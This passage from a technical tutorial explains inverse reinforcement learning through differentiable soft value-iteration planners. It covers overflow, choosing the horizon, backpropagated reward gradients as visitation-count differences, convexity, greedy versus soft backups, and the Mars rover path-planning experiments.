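Subtracting the largest action value before taking exponentials is essential even on modest maps. The largest single-precision number is about exp(88.7), and on the map with nine actions and no rewards, the sum of exponentials exceeds it at the 82nd backup. Long routes with very negative total rewards cause the opposite problem, because their exponentials round to zero and the logarithm of zero is −∞.

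The Google Maps researchers tried replacing repeated backups with a faster eigenvalue solver. The solver worked with the exponentials of the values, which shrink rapidly with distance from the destination. It was accurate near the destination, but farther away it often produced negative numbers, which have no real logarithm. Repeated backups that stored the logarithms avoided this problem.

If any action can lead to any state, the computation for one backup grows as |A| × |S|², according to *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (2018). On a grid where each move leads to one known square, it grows only as |A| × |S|. With nine actions on a 32 × 32 map, one backup then computes about 9,000 action values instead of doing 9.4 million multiplications. A graphics processor can update all the squares in parallel, but the backups must run one after another. The backward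 pass also needs memory for the backups' intermediate results.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes simplifying the road network by merging each segment that had only one exit with the segment after it, and by splitting up junctions with many exits. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, with almost no change in route quality. Merging also reduces the number of steps in a route, so a given K covers more distance.

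### Cheap cycles without discounting

Route planners often set γ = 1, since a driver has little reason to care less about the last mile than the first. Log-sum-exp may then have no finite solution, because it sums over every route to the goal, including routes with loops. Each extra step multiplies the number of routes and lowers the weight of each. If the number grows faster than the weights fall, the total is infinite.

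This can happen even if every step has a negative reward. One example is the earlier stay-or-leave problem with two ways of staying, each with a reward of −0.5, but now with γ = 1. At β = 1, each extra step multiplies the total weight of the routes by 2 × exp(−0.5) = 1.21. The value is 21 after 100 backups and 195 after 1,000, and it never converges. At K = 100, the policy leaves with a probability of less than one in a billion.

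For known transitions, let M be a matrix with an entry exp(βr) for each permitted move between non-terminal states and 0 elsewhere. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, explains the general condition that a solution exists if M's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1. This holds if every row of M sums to less than 1, which is easy to check. With nine actions and β = 1, every row does so if the reward for each step is below −log 9 ≈ −2.20.

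Solving the equations directly instead of running backups does not help. In the stay-or-leave case, it gives exp(V) = −4.7, which no real V can satisfy. Tran and colleagues report that both infinite and undefined values cause estimation runs to fail. As θ changes during training, the condition can also hold at the start and end but fail in between. The Google Maps researchers saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them by choosing starting weights and learning rates carefully.

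Cycles cause no problems when they are penalized heavily enough. For example, in a small cyclic network in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019), the values are finite and the probability that a traveller goes round two or more cycles is 0.0009.

Where cycles carry little penalty, the model can include a limit on the number of steps. Oyama allows a traveller at most T choices and excludes places from which the traveller could not reach the destination in the remaining steps. The values depend on the number of steps left, as in the exact K-step plan, and are finite for any rewards. With this limit, Oyama could estimate how much street greenery attracts pedestrians, which was not possible with the unlimited model. The limit also improved fit and prediction by excluding routes with long detours or many loops.

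### Choosing K

1. Decide whether the demonstrator had a real limit on the number of steps. If so, set K to that limit and keep the action values from every backup. Oyama suggests using the longest observed paths or the size of their detours to set the limit.
2. If there was no such limit, find the number of moves in the longest trip that the planner has to handle, counted on the planner's own grid with its obstacles. A breadth-first search from each goal gives this number. K should be at least as large, and no smaller than the longest demonstration.
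3. If γ is below 1 and the backup is log-sum-exp or mellowmax, work out how many backups bring γᴷ below the fraction of the initial error that is acceptable. Use the larger of this number and the one from step 2. If γ = 1 and the backup is log-sum-exp, check the row sums of M. If they fail the test and M's largest eigenvalue is not below 1 either, raise the step costs, discount, or impose a limit on steps.
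4. Run the planner with K and with 2K backups on the same rewards. Compare the action probabilities at the demonstrated states and the best action in every square. If they differ noticeably, double K and compare again.
5. Repeat the comparison after training, because the learned rewards may need more backups than the initial guess did, and again before using the planner on a larger map.

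## Carrying the error from observed actions back to the reward

The forward pass gives the demonstration in the running example a probability of 0.157. The backward pass computes how that probability changes with each reward. With the log-sum-exp backup, each derivative is a difference between two expected numbers of visits, so it is easy to interpret and check.

### The loss

For a demonstration s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

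L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

If there are several demonstrations, the sum runs over all of them. The probability of a whole demonstration also includes the transition probabilities. These do not depend on θ, so leaving them out does not change which θ is best, as Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021).

The loss reaches zero only if the policy assigns probability 1 to every recorded action, which is often impossible. If two routes are equally good and the demonstrators split evenly between them, the average loss per choice is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693 under any policy. Such ties occurred in Pflueger and colleagues' grid maps, which often contained several shortest paths.

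### Working backwards through the planner

The logarithm of the softmax policy is

log π(a|s) = βQ(s,a) − log Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′)).

Let y(s,a) be 1 for the action taken at a visited state and 0 for the others. Differentiating the loss for that one choice gives the error on each action value:

∂L/∂Q(s,a) = β(π(a|s) − y(s,a)).

The error is negative for the recorded action, whose value should rise, and positive for every other action. The errors at each state add up to zero.

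Q(s,a) is the reward r(s,a) plus the discounted average of the next values, so the reward receives the error on Q(s,a) unchanged. Each successor's value V(s′) receives that error times γP(s′|s,a), and a state that several actions can reach adds up what it receives from all of them. V(s′) is itself the log-sum-exp of action values from the previous backup, so its error splits among the actions there in proportion to π(a′|s′). The same two operations then apply again, one backup further down:

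```
gR(s,a) ← 0
gQ(s,a) ← β(n(s)π_K(a|s) − n(s,a))

for k = K, K−1, …, 1:
    gR(s,a) ← gR(s,a) + gQ(s,a)
    if k > 1:
        gV(s′) ← γ Σ P(s′|s,a) gQ(s,a)    (sum over all s and a)
        gQ(s,a) ← π_{k−1}(a|s) gV(s)
```

Here n(s) counts how often the demonstrations visit state s, n(s,a) counts how often they take action a there, and π_k is the softmax policy for the action values from backup k. Terminal states keep the value 0, so the program discards any error that reaches them. The reward enters every backup, so gR sums the contributions from all of them.

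### A difference between two sets of visits

An error that travels n steps through this loop picks up a factor of γⁿ and the probability of reaching the place where it arrives. Adding up the contributions from all K backups gives a discounted visitation count. Let N(x,u|s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that someone takes action u in state x, if they start with action a in s and then follow the planner's policies until K actions have passed. Let N(x,u|s) be the same number when the policy chooses the first action too. Then

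∂ log π(a|s)/∂r(x,u) = β[ N(x,u|s,a) − N(x,u|s) ].

The reward rises at places where observing the action increases the planner's expected visits and falls where it decreases them. If the observation leaves the expected visits to a place unchanged, it does not affect the reward there. For example, a driver's turn at a junction carries no information about the reward for a bridge that every route has to cross.

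Sanghvi and colleagues give a more general form, in which the gradient is the derivative of Q for the action taken minus its average over all actions under the policy. This form holds for any backup because it uses only the final softmax. Writing the gradient in terms of visitation counts requires a backup whose derivative is a policy. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) uses a greedy planner with a softmax at the end, so the visits in its gradient follow the greedy policy.

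### The gradient in the running example

At s0 the planner gives "up" a probability of 0.584 and "down" 0.416. The demonstrator went down, so the errors are +0.584 on "up" and −0.584 on "down". At s2 the errors are +0.622 on c and −0.622 on d. The errors at s0 then pass back to s1 and s2 and split there according to the softmax.

The table gives the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss, so a positive entry means the reward should increase. The entries are rounded separately.

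| Reward | From the choice at s0 | From the choice at s2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.427 | 0 | −0.427 |
| b | −0.157 | 0 | −0.157 |
| c | +0.364 | −0.622 | −0.259 |
| d | +0.220 | +0.622 | +0.843 |

The demonstrator's choice to go down raises the reward for c, because it suggests that something in s2 is valuable, and c is the most likely candidate under the initial guess. The demonstrator then takes d, which lowers the reward for c by more. The rewards for a and b both fall, even though the demonstrator never visited s1, because low rewards there help explain why the demonstrator went down.

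The four totals add up to zero. Every path collects exactly one of these rewards, so adding the same amount to all four would not change any probability.

A gradient step of size 1 changes the rewards from (1, 0, 0.5, 0) to (0.573, −0.157, 0.241, 0.843). The probability of going down rises from 0.416 to 0.578, and the probability of then taking d rises from 0.378 to 0.646. This raises the probability of the whole demonstration from 0.157 to 0.373. A second and third step of the same size raise it to 0.583 and 0.710.

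### Checking the gradient numerically

A finite-difference check tests the gradient from the backward pass using only the forward pass. Raising the reward for d from 0 to 0.01 and running the planner again gives a log-likelihood of −1.8427061. Lowering it to −0.01 gives −1.8595649. The difference divided by 0.02 is 0.84294, which agrees with the gradient to five decimal places. The same test on the reward for a gives −0.42693.

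Shifting the reward in both directions matters because the upward shift alone would give an estimate of 0.8423 for d. Single-precision numbers near 1.85 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a shift as small as 10⁻⁶ can also make the estimate wrong by several per cent. Double precision avoids this second problem.

The check is worth running on a small example before training. If a programmer collected only the error from the last backup, for instance, the gradient would be 0.622 for d and zero for a. The loss would still fall during training, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

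### From rewards to weights or a neural network

The backward pass ends with one derivative for each reward r(s,a). The chain rule then gives the derivative for each weight:

∂L/∂θⱼ = Σₛ,ₐ (∂L/∂r(s,a)) × (∂r(s,a)/∂θⱼ).

If θ holds one reward per state, this adds up the derivatives for all the actions in that state. If the reward is linear in features, r(s,a) = Σⱼ θⱼφⱼ(s,a), then ∂r(s,a)/∂θⱼ is the feature φⱼ(s,a).

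Suppose the rewards in the running example come from a single weight times the amount of some mineral on the ground. Action a leads to 1 unit, c to 0.5 and b and d to none, so a weight of 1 reproduces the initial guess. The log-likelihood gradient for this weight is

1 × (−0.427) + 0.5 × (−0.259) ≈ −0.556.

The weight should therefore fall, which lowers the rewards for both a and c, as well as the reward for that mineral on any other map.

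When a neural network computes the reward, the program passes the map of reward derivatives into the network's backward pass. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) splits the gradient at the same point, into a difference in visitation counts and the network's derivative. *Watch This* (2016) applies the same split to cost maps for driving in cities. Both methods compute the visitation counts explicitly, whereas backpropagation through the planner produces them as a by-product.

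### The link with maximum causal entropy

Gleave and Toyer derive this gradient from a different starting point. They consider all policies whose expected discounted feature totals equal the demonstrators' totals, and choose the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the entropies of the action choices, each given the state at that time. Solving this problem introduces one Lagrange multiplier per feature constraint. The resulting policy is the softmax policy from log-sum-exp value iteration, with the multipliers serving as the reward weights.

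To see that maximum likelihood gives the same weights, consider an episode of T actions with a separate policy for each time step. Let Vₜ be the value at time t, so that the subscript counts time steps and not backups, and let V_T = 0. Weight the log-probability of the action at time t by γᵗ. Since log πₜ(a|s) = β(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s)), the weighted log-likelihood with deterministic transitions is

β Σₜ γᵗ[ r(sₜ,aₜ) + γVₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ) ].

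Each next-state value cancels against the value subtracted one step later. This leaves

β[ Σₜ γᵗr(sₜ,aₜ) − V₀(s₀) ].

The derivative of V₀(s₀) with respect to a reward is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. For a linear reward, the gradient is therefore β times the difference between the observed and expected discounted feature totals, and it is zero exactly when these totals match.

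The running example meets these conditions, so we can compute the whole gradient from the path probabilities. The observed visits to (a, b, c, d) are (0, 0, 0, 1) and the expected visits are (0.427, 0.157, 0.259, 0.157). Their difference gives the totals in the table.

When transitions are random, the planner's formula uses the average of the next values, while the demonstration contains only the state that followed. The two agree on average but not in every sample, so Gleave and Toyer treat the cancellation as an approximation that is reasonable for large sets of demonstrations. They also note that the argument from entropy no longer applies when the reward is a non-linear function of θ, although the likelihood still makes sense and the method seems to work well in practice.

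Sanghvi and colleagues show that maximum causal entropy IRL is equivalent to the nested fixed point algorithm, which the economist Rust developed independently in the 1980s. In Rust's model, each action has an extra reward, or shock, that only the person choosing can see, and the person always takes the best action with the shocks included. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the choices the researcher observes follow a softmax, and the average value is the log-sum-exp.

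*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) equates the entropy bonus in this model with the expected contribution of the shocks. Under this interpretation, the bonus of 0.582 in s1 is the average shock of the action the person chooses, and the model doesn't need to assume that people value randomness for its own sake. The shocks must also be independent from one moment to the next, however, and a driver who avoids left turns all day because of a faulty indicator would violate this assumption.

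### Leaving out the discount weights

The usual loss has no factor γᵗ, and most programs use the same policy at every step. Using a single policy does not by itself change the form of the gradient. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves that with an infinite horizon and γᵗ weights, the gradient is still observed minus expected discounted features. This requires converged values, because after too few backups the V inside Q differs from the V subtracted from it, and the two do not cancel.

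Leaving out the weights changes the gradient even when the values have converged. For a complete episode with deterministic transitions, the log-likelihood becomes

β[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V(s₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ V(sₜ) ].

With an unweighted log-likelihood and γ < 1, the rewards in the demonstration count without discounting, and each later state acts as an extra starting point with a weight of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.98, the 99 later states in a demonstration of 100 actions have a combined weight of 1.98, about twice that of the actual start. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the gradient of this log-likelihood as the difference between observed and expected features from the start of the episode. This is exact for complete episodes when γ = 1, but discounting adds terms for the later states.

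The unweighted loss is the ordinary likelihood of the actions and counts them all equally. With γᵗ weights at γ = 0.98, the hundredth action counts 0.135 times as much as the first. If people choose by the planner's softmax, both losses lead to the same policy given enough data, because the expected gradient at every visited state is zero under the true reward.

The two losses lead to different rewards when the model is wrong. In the original stay-or-leave problem, let the reward for staying now be unknown and γ = 0.9. If every demonstrator stays exactly nine times before leaving, no fixed probability of leaving can reproduce their behaviour. The unweighted loss gives staying a probability of 0.90, which matches the average of nine stays. The weighted loss gives 0.94, which matches the discounted number of stays. At β = 1, the learned reward for staying is 0.125 with the unweighted loss and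 0.221 with the weighted loss.

Ratia and colleagues rewrite the unweighted log-likelihood as a sum over states, where each state counts in proportion to its demonstrated visits. Maximising it fits the planner's action probabilities to the demonstrators' action frequencies, so they class the method as policy matching rather than feature matching. Policy matching is the more direct aim for predicting what people will do next. The weighted loss is preferable when the planner has to match the demonstrators' discounted features, because it then earns the same return as they do under any reward that is linear in those features.

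### Single actions and whole paths

According to Pflueger and colleagues, the loss in maximum entropy IRL is used to maximise the probability of demonstrated trajectories, while theirs is used to maximise the probability of the individual actions. As a result, they say, the structure of the graph can give paths with similar rewards different probabilities in their system.

The choice between actions and trajectories cannot by itself cause this. With deterministic transitions, the probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities, so the log probabilities of the actions add up to the log probability of the path. The result depends on how the planner computes the action probabilities. With log-sum-exp and γ = 1, their product is exp(β(R − V(s₀))), where R is the path's total reward. This is the maximum entropy distribution over paths, so the two likelihoods are equal. With the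 Boltzmann average they differ, as the initial guess in the running example shows.

| Path | Total reward | Log-sum-exp, γ = 1 | Log-sum-exp, γ = 0.9 | Boltzmann average, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, a | 1 | 0.427 | 0.421 | 0.441 |
| up, b | 0 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.162 |
| down, c | 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.264 | 0.247 |
| down, d | 0 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.150 |

The paths through b and d both have zero total reward. They are equally likely in the first column of probabilities, but the Boltzmann average makes the path through b more likely. So Pflueger and colleagues are right about their own planner, although the backup causes the difference, not the loss. Discounting has the opposite effect and makes the path through d more likely. Their Mars planner used γ = 0.98, so switching it to log-sum-exp would not have made the likelihoods exactly equal.

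The Boltzmann average also changes the gradient. At the initial guess, the gradient is (−0.560, −0.044, −0.176, +0.779) for (a, b, c, d). The planner's expected number of visits to b is 0.162 and the demonstration contains none, but the derivative for b is only −0.044. A zero gradient under this backup therefore does not mean that the expected visits match the demonstrated ones.

Paths with equal rewards should not always have equal probabilities. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three routes with the same total reward, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. Maximum causal entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. If the two overlapping routes differ only negligibly, travellers would probably treat them as one, and it would be more realistic to give each of them a probability of 1/4 and the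 third route 1/2.

The Boltzmann average produces exactly these numbers, because a fork between two equal options adds nothing to the value. But it does so even when the shared stretch is tiny and the three routes are practically separate. Mai and colleagues proposed a model that in effect gives each state its own inverse temperature, which the program learns along with the reward, so the data can determine how far a fork counts as a real choice. In their tests on taxi routes and a grid world, this model recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard models.

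Random transitions create a larger gap. In the trajectory-level model in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021), the probability of a path is proportional to exp(R) times the probabilities of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe path that earns 1 and a shortcut that leads to either 1 or −100, each with probability 1/2. With γ = 1, the three possible paths have weights of e, e/2 and almost zero. The model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of about 1/3, almost always with the lucky outcome, which no policy could achieve. The log-sum-exp backup averages over the outcomes first, which gives the shortcut a value of −49.5, so the resulting policy almost never takes it.

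The trajectory-level model is still a sound choice for deterministic problems, but the program has to count visits correctly. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms only approximate the counts, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact algorithm improved the learned rewards. A finite-difference check would reveal such an approximation.

### When the loss is convex

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Any local minimum is then a global minimum, so the starting weights do not affect how good the final fit can be.

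With log-sum-exp and a reward that is linear in θ, the values are convex in θ. The first action values are linear, and taking the log-sum-exp, averaging over next states and adding a linear reward all preserve convexity. In the maximum entropy form, the loss is β times V₀(s₀) minus the demonstration's discounted reward, which is convex because it is a convex function minus a linear one. Zeng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an infinite horizon. The unweighted loss is also convex for complete episodes with deterministic transitions, because its additional V(sₜ) terms have a positive sign.

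If a recording stops early, the loss may not be convex. If the demonstration in the running example ended after "down", the loss would be V(s0) − V(s2), which subtracts a convex function. With a = b = 0, the rewards c = 2 and d = −2 give "down" a probability of 0.79, and so do c = −2 and d = 2. Halfway between them, at c = d = 0, the probability is only 0.5. A high value of either c or d would explain the move, and the recording isn't enough to determine which one is high.

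Small samples from a random environment can also make the action-likelihood loss non-convex, because the values of the observed next states do not cancel the planner's averages over possible next states. Directly minimising V₀(s₀) minus the observed discounted reward restores convexity, but the loss may then have no lower bound. If a coin flip leads to one of two places and the only demonstration reached the first, this loss keeps falling as the reward for the first place rises, because no policy can make the flip land that way every time. The action likelihood avoids this error because the person made no choice at the flip.

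Even a convex loss may have no minimum at finite weights. In the running example, the demonstration's probability keeps approaching 1 as the reward for d grows, so training never finishes. With the single mineral weight, the probability approaches only 0.5 as the weight goes to minus infinity, because b and d contain equally little of the mineral. Adding a penalty on large weights gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses weight decay as this penalty.

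With the Boltzmann average, the loss is not convex even when rewards are linear and episodes are complete. In the running example with b, c and d fixed at 0, the probability of "down" rises from 0.5 to 0.569 as a falls from 0 to about −1.28. As a falls further, the probability returns towards 0.5, because the planner hardly ever chooses such a bad action and its reward barely affects the value of s1. If a starts far below −1.28, the gradient is close to zero and training is very slow.

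With a neural reward network, the loss is generally non-convex whichever backup the planner uses. For non-linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero (a stationary point), which may be a local minimum or a saddle. Their bound on the number of steps needed to reduce the average squared gradient to ε grows as 1/ε².

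## What soft backups gain and lose against greedy ones

Backpropagation also works through greedy backups, because the maximum makes the action values non-differentiable only where actions tie for best. Li and colleagues introduced their smooth approximations to avoid this non-differentiability. The main drawback of greedy backups is that they pass gradients back only through the actions that are currently best.

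### The greedy gradient

Neu and Szepesvári proved that the optimal action values have a derivative with respect to θ almost everywhere, so a θ drawn at random has zero probability of landing on an exception. The proof requires γ below 1 and a reward with bounded derivatives. The derivative satisfies

∂Q\*(s,a)/∂θⱼ = ∂r(s,a)/∂θⱼ + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σᵤ π(u|s′) ∂Q\*(s′,u)/∂θⱼ,

where u runs over the actions in s′ and π is any greedy policy. This is the usual equation for the action values of a fixed policy, with ∂r/∂θⱼ in place of the reward. A program can therefore plan once with greedy backups and then evaluate the resulting policy once for each weight.

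Suppose the planner in the running example uses greedy backups and keeps the softmax with β = 1 at the output. State s1 is then worth 1 and s2 is worth 0.5. The probability of "down" is 0.378, and so is the probability of d in s2, so the demonstration has probability 0.143. The table shows the gradient of the log-likelihood.

| Reward | From the choice at s0 | From the choice at s2 | Greedy total | Log-sum-exp total |
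|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.622 | 0 | −0.622 | −0.427 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.157 |
| c | +0.622 | −0.622 | 0 | −0.259 |
| d | 0 | +0.622 | +0.622 | +0.843 |

The move down raises only the reward for c, the best action in s2 under the initial guess, even though the demonstrator did not take c. The demonstrator's choice at s2 happens to cancel this error exactly, because s1 is worth 0.5 more than s2 and c is worth 0.5 more than d. The reward for b gets no gradient, but the reward for d does, because the output softmax compares all the actions in every state the demonstrator visited. Greedy backups restrict only the part of the gradient that comes from looking ahead.

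In this example the restriction does not slow training. Three gradient steps of size 1 raise the demonstration's probability to 0.298, 0.672 and 0.775 with the greedy backup, compared with 0.373, 0.583 and 0.710 with log-sum-exp. After the second step, a has fallen below b, so b becomes the best action in s1 and starts to receive a gradient. The next few steps lower a and b alternately, while log-sum-exp lowers both together.

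Greedy backups can cause more trouble when the initial guess is worse. With a = 5 and b = d = 0, the demonstration has a probability of 0.0048 at c = 1 and 0.0049 at c = −1, but only 0.0033 at c = 0. A high reward for c makes the move down more likely, while a low one makes it more likely that the demonstrator then takes d. The loss is therefore not convex, and at c = 1 a gradient step raises the reward for c further. With log-sum-exp backups, a gradient step always lowers the reward for c, because the demonstrator never collected it.

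Li and colleagues expected a larger β in the backups to bring the loss closer to convex. This example suggests the opposite, since a β of 20 in the backups and 1 in the output softmax gives almost the same three probabilities as greedy backups. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, runs that started from different random weights ended with similar rewards.

### Ties and subgradients

If a and b tie in s1, raising a raises the state's value at a rate of 1, but lowering a does not change it, so the value has no single slope there. Any number between 0 and 1 is a subgradient, which is the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. Neu and Szepesvári use subgradients where the derivative doesn't exist, and following any one of the tied actions gives one. The loss subtracts some values, so a step based on a subgradient of the values may not reduce the loss.

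Many ties on grid maps are harmless. In the grid world of Pflueger and colleagues, the reward network takes one square at a time as input, so every free square apart from the goal gets the same reward. Two routes to the goal over the same number of free squares therefore have equal values whatever the network's weights are. The derivatives of those values with respect to the weights are equal too, so it does not matter which route the gradient follows.

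Ties matter more when every square has its own weight and all the weights start equal. A greedy backup that always picks the first tied action then sends the whole look-ahead error along one arbitrary route. Random starting weights break the ties but still leave the gradient on a single route, whereas a soft backup spreads it over all the routes.

### The SVIN experiments

Pflueger and colleagues argue that soft backups help most early in training, when the estimated reward is poor and the actions that look best may lead to the wrong places. They compared the two kinds of backup on 1,000 maps of 32 × 32 squares. For each map, they chose about 50 random pairs of start and goal and computed a shortest path between each pair with a standard search program. They tested the planner on the 10% of maps held out of training. The reward network had two layers, with 16 channels in the first and one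 output in the second.

Accuracy here is the share of steps on the demonstrated paths where the planner's best action matched the recorded one. The soft planner reached 89%, while the greedy one levelled off at about 70–75%. The earlier version of the work by Pflueger and colleagues gives almost the same result, 90% against 70–75%, on maps modelled on the distribution of rocks on Mars.

The second experiment in *Rover-IRL* used images of Jezero Crater, then a candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. A tool generated the demonstrations by finding the fastest path between two points, using rules that expert rover drivers wrote for terrain type, slope and rock abundance. The dataset had 9,010 tiles with one path each, and about 10% of them formed the test set. Accuracy reached about 75%.

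| Data | Size | Accuracy with soft backups | Accuracy with greedy backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 1,000 maps, about 50 paths each | 89% | about 70–75% |
| Jezero Crater | 9,010 tiles, one path each | about 75% | not reported |
| Curiosity's drives | about 4,700 tiles | about 50% | not reported |

The last row comes from the 2018 paper, for which Pflueger and colleagues had to stop training before accuracy levelled off. Its test tiles came from the most recent part of Curiosity's route, where the terrain could look different. The rover also made detours to examine rocks, and the planner had no information about these temporary goals.

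### What the comparison isolates

The two grid-world runs are described as differing only in the backup, so the gap of about 15 percentage points is good evidence that the soft planner works better overall. It is weaker evidence that better gradients are the reason, because the backup affects both the planner's training and its choices at test time.

Ties could account for part of the gap. With greedy backups, two equally short routes have the same value, and the program chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as the order of the actions. With the Boltzmann average, their values usually differ, because each depends on the other moves available along the way. If the search program that produced the demonstrations happened to choose the same routes as the soft planner, the soft planner would score higher without having learned a better reward. Training with each backup and then testing both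 learned rewards with both planners would separate the effect of tie-breaking from that of a better reward. Pflueger and colleagues did not report such a test or how much the results vary between random starting weights. They also did not try log-sum-exp, so the experiment does not show which soft backup is best.

Even a perfect reward would not give 100% accuracy. If one step in five offers two equally good moves and the demonstrator's choice between them is unpredictable, the highest expected accuracy is 90%. Pflueger and colleagues point out that their network cannot learn how the search program breaks ties. Some errors also occurred because the fixed number of backups was too small for parts of some maps.

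On the Jezero tiles, two paths could look nearly identical and still differ in a substantial share of their moves. Pflueger and colleagues therefore think 75% may be close to the limit. In some cases their planner seemed to choose better terrain than the expert tool, possibly because the tool's terrain labels were coarse. But some of the demonstrated paths were straight lines, and a planner that ignored the terrain would do well on those. Without such a planner's score, it is hard to tell how much of the 75% comes from what the network learned about the terrain.

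### A preference for many routes

With log-sum-exp, a region's value depends on the number of routes through it as well as their quality. Suppose one region contains a single route worth 0.5, and another contains two routes worth 0 each. The second region's value is (log 2)/β, which is more than 0.5 when β is below about 1.39. The planner then prefers the region where every route is worse. The effect grows with distance. A stretch of open ground with two equally good moves at each of ten steps contains 1,024 routes, which add 6.9 to its value at β = 1. A rover may therefore plan a detour across open ground instead of taking a short, safe pass.

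The SVIN does not have this bias, because the average of two routes worth 0 is still 0.

*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in programs that build proteins and other molecules piece by piece. At each step the program can stop or add another piece. If it has already built the best possible protein but has room for five more amino acids, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, full-length continuations. At β = 1, the finished protein would have to be worth 15 more than a typical continuation for the program to stop even half the time. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this effect accumulation. Mellowmax has the opposite problem, dilution, in which many poor continuations lower the value of one good one.

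Their remedy is a backup that lies between the two:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ p(a|s)^q exp(βQ(s,a)),

where p is a softmax with its own inverse temperature α, and q is between 0 and 1. Setting q = 0 gives log-sum-exp, and q = 1 with α = 0 gives mellowmax. With nine actions and α = β = 1, their formulas limit the error of one backup to about 0.84 when q is 0.62, compared with 2.20 for either log-sum-exp or mellowmax. When q and α are both above 0, however, poor actions can have negative gradient weights, as with the Boltzmann average, so the convergence proof for log-sum-exp does not apply. This does not matter for molecules, which the program builds without ever returning to an earlier state, but it could on a map. Jiralerspong and colleagues found better candidates with their method than with the alternatives they tested, though they did not use it to learn a reward from demonstrations.

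### Planning for later mistakes

A soft planner also values states as if it will sometimes choose badly later on. Suppose that one state has a single action worth 1 and eight worth 0, while another has nine actions worth 0.5 each. Someone who can reliably pick the best action should go to the first. At β = 1, the Boltzmann average gives the first state only 0.25 and the second 0.5. The Boltzmann average ranks the first state higher only when β is above 2.08, and log-sum-exp does so only when β is above 4.16. Avoiding the first state is sensible for a driver who sometimes misses turns, but it is a mistake for a program that will carry out its plan exactly.

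*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example where an entropy bonus makes the agent prefer the worse of two states. The agent first chooses a state, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3, because only a tenth of the choices in the good state earn 1. The softmax policy chooses the bad state about 58% of the time. Raising β above about 1.2 corrects the ranking.

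Zhang and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes the entropy bonus in its values, settled on the bad state, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), which does not, settled on the good one. They then trained both to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. SAC succeeded with simplified physics but always failed with more realistic physics, while PPO succeeded with both. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the flight result alone cannot show that entropy caused SAC's failure. In the small example, the values do show that entropy is the cause, since they follow from the definition and involve no training.

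SAC does well on many common benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the entropy bonus is generally harmful. The risk is greatest where success depends on a series of precise actions, as it might when a rover drives through a narrow gap between rocks.

### What β trades off

A larger β brings the plan closer to the best one but concentrates the gradient on fewer actions. The table shows both effects for log-sum-exp in state s1, where action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0.

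| β | Share of the error at s1 that reaches b | Value of s1 above the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 6.44 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At β = 20 the backup is still smooth, but b receives practically no gradient. In general, an action worth g less than the best one receives exp(−βg) times as much of the error as the best one does. A reasonable starting β makes βg about 1 at typical decisions, which gives a factor of about 0.37. Once βg reaches 5, the factor is below 0.01 and most of the benefit over greedy backups is lost.

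Li and colleagues tested how large β must be for the soft values to match the greedy ones. On 5 × 5 grids with γ = 0.9, the two were nearly identical when β was above 20 for log-sum-exp, or when p was above 500 for the p-norm. They measured the match by correlation, which does not detect a constant added to every value. With four actions, log-sum-exp at β = 20 could still exceed the optimal values by up to 0.69, on a map where the only reward was 1. A constant offset would not affect the policy, so correlation is a reasonable measure for planning, but not for uses that need the values themselves.

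Li and colleagues recommend the largest β that does not cause overflow. A large β helps match the greedy values but does not help spread the gradient. A program that subtracts the largest action value before taking exponentials avoids this overflow, so following the advice would mean raising β until the backups were nearly greedy. In their comparison with other IRL methods, they used a β of only 10 in the log-sum-exp backups.

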